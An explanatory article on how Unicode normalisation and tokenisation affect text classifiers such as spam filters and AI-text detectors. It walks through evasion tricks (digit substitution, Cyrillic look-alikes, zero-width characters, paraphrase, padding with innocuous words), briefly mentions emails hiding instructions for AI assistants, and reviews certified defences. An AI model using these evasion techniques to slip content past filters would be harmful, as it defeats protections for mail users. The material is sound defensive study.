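# How text normalisation and tokenisation affect a classifier's accuracy and its resistance to simple evasion

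## What happens to a text before a classifier reads it

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, spam filters separate spam from other email, toxicity detectors separate abusive comments from acceptable ones, and AI-text detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Most classifiers learn from examples. People label each text in a collection with its correct class, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Developers can also write the rules by hand, such as a list of suspicious words, but Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, that such rules are fragile when situations or data change.

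Before text reaches the learned part of a classifier, a front end converts it to numbers in two steps. Normalisation rewrites the text so that different written forms of the same thing become identical. Tokenisation then cuts the text into units and replaces each unit with a number. The classifier cannot distinguish spellings that the front end merges, and it may treat spellings that stay separate as unrelated words.

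### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, which people read as the probability that the text belongs to the target class. Logistic regression, the method that Jurafsky and Martin use to introduce the subject, shows where such a score comes from. Each measurable property of the text, or feature, has a value x and a learned weight w. The classifier multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b, the bias:

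z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

It then squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A positive weight counts as evidence for the class and a negative weight as evidence against it. In a classifier for favourable reviews, "awesome" would have a high positive weight and "abysmal" a very negative one.

The classifier turns its score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. The textbook default is 0.5, but the operator can choose another value. Course notes from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, point out that moving the threshold can change the decision but not the probability. A mail provider that worries about losing a real invoice might flag only messages that score above 0.95 and accept more spam.

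### One message through the front end

A computer stores the message "Claim your FREE prize now!" as a series of code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. Unicode covers more than 150,000 characters, and its code points are usually written in hexadecimal after the prefix "U+". The capital C is U+0043, the "a" is U+0061 and a space is U+0020. The message has 26 code points, including the four spaces and the exclamation mark. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a bold "a" and an italic "a" from two fonts share the code point U+0061, even though they look different. Two characters with different code points can also look exactly alike on screen.

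Normalisation comes next. A common choice is to put everything into lower case, which gives "claim your free prize now!". *Normalization and pre-tokenization*, part of a course by Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the software to run them, shows this step in the "uncased" version of BERT, a widely used language model from Google. The input "Héllò hôw are ü?" becomes "hello how are u?", without capitals or accents. In the prize message, "FREE" is now the same four code points as "free", so the text no longer shows that the sender was shouting.

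The tokeniser then makes a rough first split, using rules that differ between models. BERT's tokeniser splits at spaces and punctuation, giving six pieces here: "claim", "your", "free", "prize", "now" and "!". The tokeniser for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, splits in similar places but keeps the spaces. Google's T5 tokeniser splits only at spaces, so "now!" stays whole at this stage.

Each piece left after any further cutting is a token. The tokeniser looks it up in the vocabulary, the model's fixed list of tokens, and passes on its number in that list. The six numbers might be 412, 17, 88, 903, 64 and 5 (invented for illustration). In a real example, Hugging Face's *Tokenizers* gives BERT's output for "Using a transformer network is simple" as 7993, 170, 11303, 1200, 2443, 1110, 3014. There are seven numbers for six words because this tokeniser cuts "transformer" into "transform"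 and "er". The numbers are only labels, so their size has no meaning, and 903 contains no information about the letters in "prize". A model can still learn something about spelling indirectly from its training data.

Current software follows the same order. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, the reference page for its tokenising library, lists a normaliser, a pre-tokeniser that roughly splits the text, a model that turns words into vocabulary numbers, and a post-processor that can add markers at the start and end of the text.

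The learned part then computes a score from simple word counts. The weights are 0.9 for "claim", 0.1 for "your", 1.2 for "free", 1.6 for "prize", 0.4 for "now" and 0.3 for the exclamation mark, with a bias of −3.0 (again invented). The weights add up to 4.5, so z is 1.5 and the score is 0.82. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags the message as spam.

### The same message in words, pieces and characters

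The simplest design is a word tokeniser, whose vocabulary is a list of whole words. No such list is ever complete, because larger collections of text keep adding new words. Jurafsky and Martin count about 38,000 distinct words in the Brown corpus, a collection of 1 million words of English, and about 2 million in COCA, a collection of 440 million. A word tokeniser replaces every word missing from its list with the same placeholder, the unknown token. It also stores related words such as "dog" and "dogs" as separate entries, with no link between them.

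Subword tokenisers keep common words whole and split rare ones into pieces, so "transformer" might become "transform" and "er". Byte-pair encoding and alternative methods choose the pieces using statistics from a large body of text, and vocabularies typically contain 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. A character tokeniser treats every letter, space and mark as a token. It needs only a small vocabulary, and unknown characters are rare, but the sequences are much longer and individual tokens carry very little meaning.

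Here is the prize message under each design, before and after someone replaces the "i" in "prize" with the digit 1. The subword split is only an example, since real splits depend on the tokeniser's vocabulary.

| Tokeniser | "claim your free prize now!" | "claim your free pr1ze now!" |
|---|---|---|
| Word | claim · your · free · prize · now · ! | claim · your · free · (unknown) · now · ! |
| Subword | claim · your · free · prize · now · ! | claim · your · free · pr · 1 · ze · now · ! |
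| Character | 26 tokens, one per character | 26 tokens, of which one differs |

The word and subword tokenisers produce the same tokens for the unedited message, because all its words are common. Their tokens differ only where "prize" has been changed to "pr1ze". The word tokeniser replaces "pr1ze" with the unknown token, so the weight of 1.6 for "prize" is no longer counted. If the unknown token has a weight of zero, z drops from 1.5 to −0.1 and the score from 0.82 to 0.475, and the message reaches the inbox. The subword tokeniser keeps every character of "pr1ze", but splits it into fragments that appear mostly in other contexts in the training data, "pr" perhaps in rare surnames and "1" in dates and prices, so their weights have little to do with prizes.

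The character tokeniser keeps the most tokens intact in this comparison, 25 of 26, but it may not give the best classifier. Letter counts are almost useless for identifying spam, so a model that uses a character tokeniser has to learn to recognise words from the order of their letters, whereas a word tokeniser supplies them directly.

### Why the learned part needs tokens it recognises

The scoring above used a bag-of-words model, which counts each word and ignores word order. UMass lecture slides illustrate it with the sentence "i hate the actor i love the movie", which has the same representation as "actor i i the the love movie hate". The model is crude but can work well for many tasks. It stores everything it learns as one weight per vocabulary entry, so a disguised word either has no weight or has one learned from something else.

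Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia (2024), in *The Text Classification Pipeline*, describe how neural networks gradually replaced such models during the 2010s. The dominant design today is the transformer, used in models such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5. A transformer uses each token's number to look up a long list of learned values, called the token's embedding. Its layers then adjust each embedding based on the other tokens in the text, and a final step turns the result into a score, much as logistic regression does. Unlike a bag-of-words model, a transformer may be able to guess the damaged word from its context, here "claim your free" and "now". But each embedding belongs to a particular token, so when "prize" turns into three unrelated pieces, the transformer starts with the wrong embeddings.

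In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) tested how well nine sentence-embedding models scored the similarity of two sentences after a share of the words was deleted or the same share of the characters was replaced at random. Quality fell roughly as e^(−kε), where ε is the share of words or characters damaged. Across the nine models, k ranged from 1.41 to 1.57 for deleted words and from 5.68 to 8.70 for replaced characters. At 10% damage, these curves imply that a model keeps about 86% of its quality when words are deleted, but only 42% to 57% when characters are replaced.

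Tao and colleagues attribute the difference between character noise and word deletion to tokenisation. Deleting a word removes its tokens and leaves the rest alone, while replacing a character makes the tokeniser split the surrounding word anew. At equal rates of damage, character noise changed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as word deletion. Some of that gap arises because replacing one character in ten affects about 41% of five-letter words, whereas deleting one word in ten affects only 10%. The figures therefore do not mean that a single typo does several times the harm of a single missing word. For the same amount of change in the tokens, removing a content word disturbed the embedding more than respelling one. The better evidence for their explanation is that models with the same tokeniser reacted to character noise much more alike than models with different ones, and that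 a character-level model, which has no larger tokens to break, held up well. However, they also cite earlier experiments by Belinkov and Bisk in which typos badly damaged character-level translation systems.

The edits that break tokens vary by tokeniser. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, found that those that split text into whole words were more vulnerable to typing errors than those that use smaller pieces, which split the text more consistently. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) reports that deleting a letter often moves a sentence's embedding far from anything in the training data, while changing the case usually leaves the word as one token and moves the embedding only slightly. But a change of case can split a word. Jurafsky and Martin note that the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o treats "anyhow" in mid-sentence as one token, but "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence as two, "Any"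 and "how".

### Families of surface edit

A surface edit changes the characters of a text and leaves its meaning clear to a human reader. The main families are these:

| Family | Example | What changes in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | "przie", "prze" | Letters swap places, drop out, repeat or give way to others |
| Digits for letters | "pr1ze" | The code point of a digit replaces that of a letter |
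| Added or removed spaces | "pri ze", "freeprize" | Word boundaries move |
| Case changes | "PrIzE" | Capitals have code points of their own |
| Punctuation inside words | "pr.ize" | An extra mark appears, and many tokenisers cut there |
| Look-alike letters | "claim" with a Cyrillic "a" | U+0430 replaces U+0061, and the word looks the same |
| Zero-width characters | "prize" with an invisible character inside | An extra code point appears in the data and nothing on screen |

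People can read most misspelled words easily. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, review psychological research in which readers understood words with scrambled inner letters with little difficulty, and they give "cl0sed" as an example of a word that stays readable because the substituted character looks like the original. They also separate accidental misspellings from deliberate ones, not all of which are hostile. Someone might stretch "wow" over a dozen letters for emphasis, for example. A filter that treated every odd spelling as a sign of spam would therefore count typos and emphasis against legitimate messages.

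Zero-width characters are different because the reader can't see them. While searching emails for invisible text that carried instructions for AI assistants, Microsoft (2026) found a large phishing campaign that used such characters in fraudulent emails on financial themes. Techno-Science's *These invisible characters fool some anti-phishing filters* describes how the senders put them in the middle of words such as "funding", so that software could receive fragments where the recipient read a normal word. Microsoft's tools detected more than 1.3 million of these messages on 9 February 2026 and over 2.3 million on some later days, until the volume dropped sharply in mid-May. By Microsoft's own count, the trick was of limited use to the senders, because other defences caught more than 99% of the messages. Modern mail filters check the sender, the links and the pattern of sending as well as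 the text.

Some ways of evading a filter don't disguise any characters, so character clean-up doesn't stop them. One is to paraphrase the message. "Pick up the gift we are holding for you" makes much the same offer as the prize message without using any of its words. Another is to add innocuous words. If "thanks" has a weight of −0.9 and "meeting" has a weight of −1.1, appending both to the original message lowers z from 1.5 to −0.5 and the score to 0.38. "Prize" is still correctly spelled and counted in full, but the added words outweigh it.

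*NormDetect* (2026), which presents an AI-text detector that normalises its input, finds the same divide in how often human writing is wrongly flagged. It applied eleven kinds of alteration to 1,000 human-written documents. Ten of these kept the writer's wording, and under them the detector stayed within its limit of wrongly flagging at most 1% of human texts. Binoculars, an existing detector, exceeded that limit when it was run without normalisation on texts containing zero-width spaces, so normalisation also protects people whose documents happen to contain invisible characters. The eleventh alteration, paraphrase by a language model, pushed every detector in the comparison past 1%, though it is debatable whether those flags were mistakes, since the model had chosen the words.

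### Measuring the result

Suppose a spam filter receives 1,000 messages, 900 harmless and 100 spam. It flags 80 of the spam messages and 9 of the harmless ones. The course slides *Text Classification* (2026) give the usual formula for accuracy, which is the number of correct decisions divided by the number of all decisions. Here that is (80 + 891) / 1,000, or 97.1%. If nobody has edited the messages to mislead the filter, this figure is its clean accuracy. Clean messages can still contain accidental typos, emoji and stray capitals, which are common in ordinary mail.

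Accuracy makes a filter look better than it is when most texts are harmless. A filter that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate on these messages. Counting the two kinds of error separately is more informative. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the filter wrongly flags, here 9 out of 900, or 1%. The detection rate is the share of spam that it catches, here 80%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate. Researchers therefore often set the threshold so that the filter flags a fixed share of harmless texts, for example 1%, and report the share of the target class it catches as the detection rate at 1% false positives.

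Suppose we make one surface edit to each of the 1,000 messages, such as replacing a letter with a digit, and run the filter again at the same threshold. If 40 of the 80 spam messages it used to catch now get through and nothing else changes, the flip rate, the share of predictions that change when the input is edited, is 40 out of 1,000, or 4%. The detection rate halves, from 80% to 40%, but accuracy falls only from 97.1% to 93.1%. Among the spam messages alone, the flip rate is 40%. Flips can also correct errors. If the edit had led the filter to catch spam that it previously missed, both the flip rate and the accuracy would have risen.

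All these figures describe a single edit, but a spammer whose first spelling fails can try another. A stricter measure for that situation is robust accuracy, the share of texts that a classifier gets right under every permitted edit.

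## Setting the goal: merging disguised spellings without losing meaning

A front end that turns "pr1ze" and other variants back into "prize" can defeat a sender who keeps trying new spellings. But merging spellings also removes differences that carry meaning. A front end that deleted every vowel would undo many misspellings of "loan", but it would also reduce "loan", "lean" and "line" to the same two letters.

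Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, put this trade-off into a form that a developer can calculate. They split a classifier f into an encoding function α, which rewrites the text x, and a model g, which classifies the result:

f(x) = g(α(x))

In their experiments, α is a normalisation step that replaces words with other words, and g is BERT with its own tokeniser. A good α needs high stability, which means that all the edited versions of a text receive the same encoding as the original, or very few different ones. It also needs high fidelity, which means that different texts receive different encodings, so that a model trained on the encodings can still perform its task. α has to balance the two, because giving every text the same encoding would be perfectly stable but make the classifier useless, and leaving every text unchanged would preserve fidelity but give no protection.

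How much detail an encoding must preserve depends on the classifier's task. In an example from Jones and colleagues, 2 and 6 can share an encoding if a program predicts the remainder after division by 2, but not if it predicts the remainder after division by 3. Similarly, a spam filter can safely merge "colour" with "color", but a classifier that guesses whether a writer is British can't. Jones and colleagues wanted one encoding function for many tasks, so they cautiously kept common words apart.

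### Robust accuracy and attack accuracy

Let B(x) stand for all the texts that an attacker may produce from x, including x itself, and let y be the correct class. Write 1[…] for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The three accuracies are then averages over the test texts:

clean accuracy = average of 1[f(x) = y]

robust accuracy = average of the minimum, over all x′ in B(x), of 1[f(x′) = y]

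attack accuracy = average of 1[f(a(x)) = y]

In the last line, a is a search procedure and a(x) is the edited text it returns. The minimum in the second line means that a text counts as a failure if even one edit succeeds.

Attack accuracy can't be lower than robust accuracy. If a classifier gets every text in B(x) right, it also gets a(x) right, because a(x) is one of them. The reverse doesn't hold, since the search may miss an edit that would have fooled the classifier. A high attack accuracy can therefore mean that the classifier is robust or that the search was poor. A better search, especially one adapted to the defence, can only bring attack accuracy closer to robust accuracy.

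The search is hard because so many edits are possible. With one small edit allowed in each word, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants. The film reviews in one of Jones and colleagues' test sets have about 10^97 on average, which is too many to run a classifier on.

A certificate is a calculation that, when it succeeds, proves that no permitted edit changes the prediction. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes certificates as sound but not complete, meaning that a text that passes is safe, but one that fails may be safe too. The share of texts that a classifier both gets right and can certify is therefore a lower bound on its robust accuracy.

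A stable front end allows an exact calculation instead. Jones and colleagues encode each word separately, so the permitted edits to a word can produce only a short list of tokens, and combining these lists gives every possible encoding of the sentence. If 400 million variants of a review have only three encodings between them, three runs of the model show whether it misclassifies any variant. With their better encoding function, 66% of the film reviews had a single encoding across all their variants, and most texts had fewer than nine. For the 0.009% of test texts with more than 10,000 encodings, they assumed the attacker would succeed.

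### Deciding which words to merge

In this scheme, an attacker may make one edit to each word: insert a lowercase letter, delete a letter, replace a letter or swap two neighbouring letters. The first and last letters must stay as they are. Jones and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with short words including "at", "abet", "about" and "aunt". Both "at" and "aunt" can turn into "aut", both "at" and "abet" can turn into "aet", and both "abet" and "about" can turn into "abot". A front end that receives "aut" cannot recover the original word from the spelling alone. However, "at" and "about" have no typo in common, because after one edit "at" has at most three letters and "about" has at least four.

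The encoding function sorts the vocabulary into clusters, and all the words in a cluster become the same token. A typo receives the token of the most frequent word that it could have come from, so "aet" goes to the cluster of "at". A string that is not a typo of any known word becomes an unknown token. It remains to choose the clusters, and for this Jones and colleagues give each of the two properties a sum. Stability is

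Stab = −Σ ρ(w) · |B_π(w)|

where ρ(w) is the relative frequency of word w and |B_π(w)| is the number of different tokens that w and its permitted typos can become. The best possible value is −1, when every word leads to exactly one token. Fidelity is

Fid = −Σ ρ(w) · ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²

Here v(w) is a list of zeros with a single 1 in w's position, and μ(w) is the average of these lists over all the words in w's cluster, weighted by frequency. The squared distance between them is zero for a word that has a cluster to itself. In a shared cluster, it is small for a word that dominates the cluster and large for a rare one. The average is weighted by frequency because a model trained on the merged token learns to treat it much like the most common word in the cluster. Merging "abet" into "at" therefore does little harm to sentences with "at" and more to the few sentences with "abet", while merging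 two common words damages many sentences.

A weight γ between 0 and 1 combines the two:

Φ = γ · Fid + (1 − γ) · Stab

The aim is to make Φ as large as possible. Jones and colleagues write "minimize" here and in an appendix, but both sums are penalties with a minus sign in front, and the procedure in their main text merges clusters only while Φ increases.

Suppose that the four words are the whole vocabulary and that "at" makes up 60% of the text, "about" 30%, "aunt" 8% and "abet" 2% (invented frequencies). With γ at 0.3, the value that Jones and colleagues used, the sums come out as follows:

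| Clusters | Stab | Fid | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every word alone | −1.14 | 0 | −0.798 |
| "at" with "aunt"; the others alone | −1.04 | −0.141 | −0.770 |
| "at" with "aunt" and "abet"; "about" alone | −1.02 | −0.176 | −0.767 |
| All four together | −1.00 | −0.543 | −0.863 |

When each word is in its own group, edits of "abet" can produce four different tokens and edits of "aunt" can produce two, but both words are rare, so stability is only slightly below its maximum. Putting all four words in one group makes stability perfect, but it also makes it impossible to tell "at" from "about".

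Jones and colleagues tried two ways of forming clusters. The simpler one links any two words that share a typo, then merges all words linked directly or through other words into one cluster. These clusters, called connected components, maximise stability. In the example, they produce the last row of the table, because "at" is linked to "abet" and "abet" to "about", although "at" and "about" share no typo. Such chains can be long in a vocabulary of 100,000 words.

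The alternative, agglomerative clustering, starts with every word in its own cluster and repeatedly makes the merger that raises Φ the most, until no merger raises it. In the example, it first joins "at" and "aunt", then adds "abet", and stops because adding "about" would lower Φ. An attacker can still turn "abet" into either of two tokens, but the two common words stay apart. Because the procedure considers only one merger at a time, it may not find the best clustering overall.

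### What the guarantee cost

Jones and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests. One task is to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and the others involve pairs of texts, for example deciding whether two questions mean the same thing or whether one sentence follows from another. The attacker could edit every word in the way described above. The three baselines were BERT with ordinary training, BERT trained on extra copies of the examples with random typos, and BERT with a typo corrector in front of it. The corrector, from *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* by Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, guesses the intended word before the classifier reads it. The figures are average percentages over the six tasks.

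| System | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | not computable |
| BERT with augmented training data | 83.1 | 12.2 | not computable |
| BERT with a typo corrector | 78.2 | 35.3 | not computable |
| BERT with connected components | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| BERT with agglomerative clusters | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

The comparison with the typo corrector understates the encodings' advantage. The 71.3% holds against every permitted edit, whereas the 35.3% was measured with a weak search that considered only a handful of variants of each word. The corrector's robust accuracy can only be 35.3% or lower, so the difference is at least 36 points. The encodings also did better than the corrector had in Pruthi and colleagues' own, easier test. On the film reviews, the corrector reached 75.0% when the attacker could edit one word per review, and the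 agglomerative clusters reached 80.7% when the attacker could edit every word. On every task, though, editing four words was enough to reduce the agglomerative system's accuracy to its guaranteed level.

The agglomerative clusters lowered clean accuracy by an average of 10.1 points, but the drop was only 3.9 points on one of the paraphrase tasks and 15.5 on MNLI, where the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. That judgement can depend on a single short word, and short words are the easiest to confuse. On RTE, a smaller task of the same kind with two possible answers, robust accuracy was 49.8%, about the same as guessing. Recognising the tone of a review needs less precision, and guaranteed accuracy on that task was 80.7%, close to the clean accuracy of 83.1%. A spam or toxicity filter is probably more like the review task, because the evidence is usually spread over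 several words, but Jones and colleagues didn't test one.

Whether losing ten points of accuracy on clean text is acceptable depends on how much of the incoming text attackers have edited to mislead the classifier. On the average figures, and counting all errors as equally bad, the agglomerative system makes fewer mistakes than plain BERT once more than about 13.5% of texts come from an attacker. Against BERT with the typo corrector, the break-even point is about 5.5%. Both points would be lower if the attacker searched harder than Jones and colleagues did. In most mail or comment systems, though, the large majority of texts are clean, and it is hard to justify a filter that misclassifies one more ordinary message in ten.

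The loss in clean accuracy also depends on which edits the front end has to handle. In a separate experiment, the attacker could reorder the inner letters of a word but not change them. Plain BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 15.7% under this attack. A simple encoding counters it by keeping each word's first and last letters and sorting the rest alphabetically. Every scrambled version of a word then gets the same encoding, so clean, attack and robust accuracy were all 81.4%, only 4.8 points below plain BERT's clean accuracy.

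*Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) counted how many words this kind of sorting confuses. Of the 1,094,782 distinct words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, only 1,372 collide with another word when their inner letters are sorted, as "form" does with "from". Sorting all the letters makes 13,904 collide. Some of the colliding words are very common, so they appear in about 2.5 million sentences. Sperduti and Moreo removed the colliding word from each of these sentences and tested whether BERT could pick it out from the words it collides with. In 96.58% of cases, BERT gave the original word the highest probability.

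This result helps explain why sorting does little harm, because a model that reads the whole sentence can often recover what the front end has merged. The figure is optimistic because the rest of each sentence was intact, while a real front end would have sorted every word. The result also applies only when the merged words have different uses. Single-letter edits connect far more words, and some of these, such as "cat" and "cut", can appear in similar sentences.

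The weight γ lets a developer choose a point between these extremes. As Jones and colleagues raised it from 0 on the film reviews, clean accuracy rose steadily, and so did the gap between clean and robust accuracy. Robust accuracy rose at first, then fell once the gap grew faster than clean accuracy. Merging as much as possible was not best even for robust accuracy, because classifying all variants of a text the same way does not help if the classifier gets the original wrong.

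### What the guarantee leaves out

The 71.3% holds only for the edits in B(x). Jones and colleagues excluded added and removed spaces. They also excluded changes to the first and last letters of a word, citing psychological research on how people read scrambled words. B(x) therefore allows "Thae mvie wis misreable" but not "th movie as miserable". Of the surface edits in the previous section, the guarantee covers a single typo inside each word. It doesn't cover "pri ze", "freeprize", two typos in the same word, or digits and look-alike letters in place of ordinary ones.

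Edits outside the rules can seriously harm such a system. If someone replaces the "i" in "prize" with its Cyrillic lookalike, the result is not a permitted typo of any English word. Unless an earlier step has restored the Latin letter, the encoding function turns the string into the unknown token, and the classifier loses the word completely. Changing the first letter can be worse, because the new string may be a permitted typo of another word and receive that word's token.

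Some of these gaps are easy to close by adding edits to B(x) or by cleaning the characters first. Cleaning suits look-alike letters, since hardly any ordinary English word depends on the difference between a Latin and a Cyrillic "a". Edits to outer letters are harder, because allowing them would connect "cat" with "hat" and "car" as well as with "cut", so clusters would grow and fidelity would fall. The method in its present form can't handle added spaces, because it encodes one word at a time and an added space changes the word boundaries.

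### Guarantees that count edits

Later research has mostly defined the permitted edits by how many there are. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Counted in characters, the distance from "prize" to either "pr1ze" or "pri ze" is 1. A guarantee at distance 2 covers any two such edits anywhere in the text, including at the edges of words.

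Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, obtain such a guarantee by limiting how fast the classifier's scores can change. Their method, LipsLev, looks at the margin, the difference between the score of the predicted class and that of the runner-up. Suppose that one character edit can change the margin by at most G, a number known as the Lipschitz constant. The prediction then stays the same for at least

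k = ⌊margin / G⌋

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. With a margin of 2.6 and a G of 1, no two edits can flip the decision. During training, LipsLev divides the output of each layer by that layer's own constant, which keeps G for the whole classifier at 1 or below. Checking a text takes one run of the model.

The limits on the scores make the classifier much less accurate. On AG-News, a set of news items sorted by topic, the best version had a clean accuracy of 74.80%. LipsLev could guarantee an accuracy of 38.80% under one edit and 13.93% under two. On film reviews, the same small architecture was between 86% and 89% accurate with ordinary training and between 63% and 67% accurate with the limits.

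The AG-News figures also show how loose each kind of bound can be. For a single edit, Abad Rocamora and colleagues could test every variant, up to 85,686 per text, and found a true robust accuracy of 62.07%. The Charmer attack had estimated it at 62.20%, while the certified figure was more than 23 points too low. At two edits there were too many variants to test, and the two methods show only that robust accuracy lies between 13.93% and 46.47%. A strong search over a small set of edits can therefore come very close to the true figure, but only an exact calculation can show how close.

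LipsLev works on a small convolutional network that reads single characters. Extending it to models such as BERT is difficult, partly because changing one character can replace several subword tokens. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list the lack of a Lipschitz constant for tokenisers first among the open problems. Another difficulty is that transformers' scores have no general limit on how fast they can change. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, also presents LipsLev as a method for convolutional text classifiers.

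Another approach avoids both obstacles because it doesn't depend on how the model or its tokeniser works inside. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) splits a message at its spaces, deletes most of the words at random, and gives the rest to RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. It repeats this thousands of times and takes a vote. If two messages differ in one word, they leave the same text whenever that word is deleted. When the system deletes 90% of the words, this happens nine times in ten, so changing one word can shift at most a tenth of the vote. After r changed words, at least 0.9^r of a unanimous vote is guaranteed to stay the same. That share is 53% for six words and 48%, less than a majority, for seven, so a fixed deletion rate of 90% can protect a two-way decision against at most six changed words. *CERT-ED* (2024) used a fixed rate of this kind. AdaptDel deletes a larger share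 of longer messages, which can spare more words and so tolerate more edits.

On SpamAssassin, a public collection of spam and ordinary email with an average of 228 words per message, RoBERTa had a clean accuracy of 98.02%. AdaptDel kept 97.73% and guaranteed its decisions against 6.25 edits on average. A version with deletion rates tuned to message length kept 96.93% and guaranteed its decisions against 12.35 edits. Clean accuracy fell further on tasks where individual words matter more, from 93.48% to 87.99% on film reviews and from 69.25% to 56.98% on predicting the number of stars in a Yelp review.

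These edits apply to whole words, so "pr1ze", "prize" with a Cyrillic letter and "prize" with an invisible character inside each count as one replaced word, however many characters the sender changes. "Pri ze" counts as two edits, a replacement and an insertion. The guarantee therefore covers every disguise that *Robust Encodings* leaves out, as well as added innocent words, but only for a handful of words per message. *Robust Encodings* allows an edit in every word but restricts its form. Neither guarantee covers a spammer who disguises twenty words with look-alike letters.

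Huang and colleagues estimate the vote from a sample, so their certificates hold with 95% confidence. Each message needs 5,000 runs of the model, which took two to four seconds on SpamAssassin with a powerful graphics processor. That speed is acceptable for an audit but slow for a mail server.

Some guarantees for text don't cover insertions and deletions. *CluCERT* (2025), which certifies large language models, compares two texts position by position and counts the tokens that differ. If the tokens are subword pieces, even "pr1ze" can fall outside such a guarantee, because the tokeniser may split it into three pieces where "prize" was one, which changes the length of the sequence.

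Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation needed for certification by replacing the certificate with a simpler test, such as whether the model's score exceeds a cut-off. They use a sample of ordinary inputs to set the cut-off so that the test rarely approves a prediction that an edit has flipped. In their main experiment, on images, certification then took one run of the model instead of 1,950, but the share of certified inputs fell from 70% to 56%. For text, they calibrated the test for insertions only.

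The guarantee that takes less computation holds on average over all inputs, not for each input or class. With a limit of 5%, at most one input in twenty may be both flipped by an edit and wrongly approved. If a tenth of all mail is spam, those failures could all be spam, so half the spam could get through without breaking the guarantee.

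## Cleaning up Unicode: equivalent codes, invisible characters, look-alike letters and accents

The word clusters in *Robust Encodings* reduce accuracy because they merge words with different meanings. Character clean-up starts with differences that exist only in the code points, which no reader would notice and which can be removed with almost no loss of accuracy. Merging letters that only look alike is riskier, and so is removing accents, which distinguish words in many languages.

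### Why one visible string has several encodings

The "ñ" in the Spanish word "año" (year) can be stored as the single code point U+00F1 or as an ordinary "n" (U+006E) followed by a combining tilde (U+0303), which software draws over the letter before it. Both versions of the word look the same on screen, but a word tokeniser with only one of them in its vocabulary may replace the other with the unknown token.

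Most of these duplicates exist because Unicode had to work with older character sets. It took over their ready-made accented letters, but it also has separate marks for building letters that no older set contained. A few symbols have two codes, such as the Swedish letter "Å" (U+00C5), which is also encoded as the angstrom sign (U+212B).

*Unicode Normalization Forms* (Unicode Consortium, 2026) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent texts represent the same characters and should always look and behave the same, like the two versions of "ñ". Compatibility equivalence is looser and includes texts that may look different. It links the full-width "Ａ" of Japanese typography to "A", the one-character ligature "ﬁ" to "f" and "i", and the superscript "²" to "2".

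### The four normal forms

A normal form sets one encoding for each group of equivalents. NFD repeatedly splits characters into letters and marks as far as canonical equivalence allows, so the Vietnamese "ế" becomes "ê" with an acute accent and then "e" with a circumflex and an acute. It also puts marks into a fixed order, because a writer can enter a dot above a letter and a dot below it in either order. NFC does the same and then recombines letters and marks wherever a suitable single code point exists. NFKD and NFKC, where the K stands for compatibility, also replace compatibility variants.

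| Input | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ñ as one code point, U+00F1 | 00F1 | 006E 0303 | 00F1 | 006E 0303 |
| ñ as two, U+006E U+0303 | 00F1 | 006E 0303 | 00F1 | 006E 0303 |
| Angstrom sign, U+212B | 00C5 | 0041 030A | 00C5 | 0041 030A |
| Full-width A, U+FF21 | FF21 | FF21 | 0041 | 0041 |
| Ligature ﬁ, U+FB01 | FB01 | FB01 | 0066 0069 | 0066 0069 |
| Cyrillic a, U+0430 | 0430 | 0430 | 0430 | 0430 |

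NFC improves consistency with almost no drawbacks. It gives all canonically equivalent texts the same encoding, which is the stability that Jones and colleagues ask for, and it merges only texts that a reader couldn't tell apart. It is also fast, since most text is already in NFC and software can check this quickly. None of the four forms changes plain English text in ASCII, the set of 128 basic characters.

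Joining two normalised strings can produce an unnormalised one. If an email's subject ends in "a" and its body starts with a combining circumflex, joining them directly produces a two-code-point "â". A front end should therefore join the parts of a message before normalising them.

NFKC undoes more disguises, turning full-width "ｐｒｉｚｅ" into "prize" and doing the same for the mathematical bold and italic letters that people use to imitate formatting on social media. But the Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because the differences they remove can carry meaning. For example, "10⁵" becomes "105", and "2¼" becomes "21⁄4" because NFKC expands the fraction without adding a space before it. These losses hardly matter to a spam filter, but they could mislead a classifier that sorts scientific abstracts or checks recipes.

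### Look-alike letters

None of the forms changes the Cyrillic "a" in the last row, because Unicode treats it as a letter of another alphabet. There is good reason to keep the alphabets separate, since the Cyrillic letters that look like "p" and "c" stand for the sounds r and s.

For look-alikes, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) provides a separate table of confusable characters. Each entry maps a character to a prototype, which is one or more characters that represent the same shape. The Cyrillic "с", U+0441, maps to the Latin "c", and "œ" maps to "o" followed by "e". Two strings are confusable if they have the same skeleton. For left-to-right text, software computes the skeleton in four steps:

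1. Convert the string to NFD.
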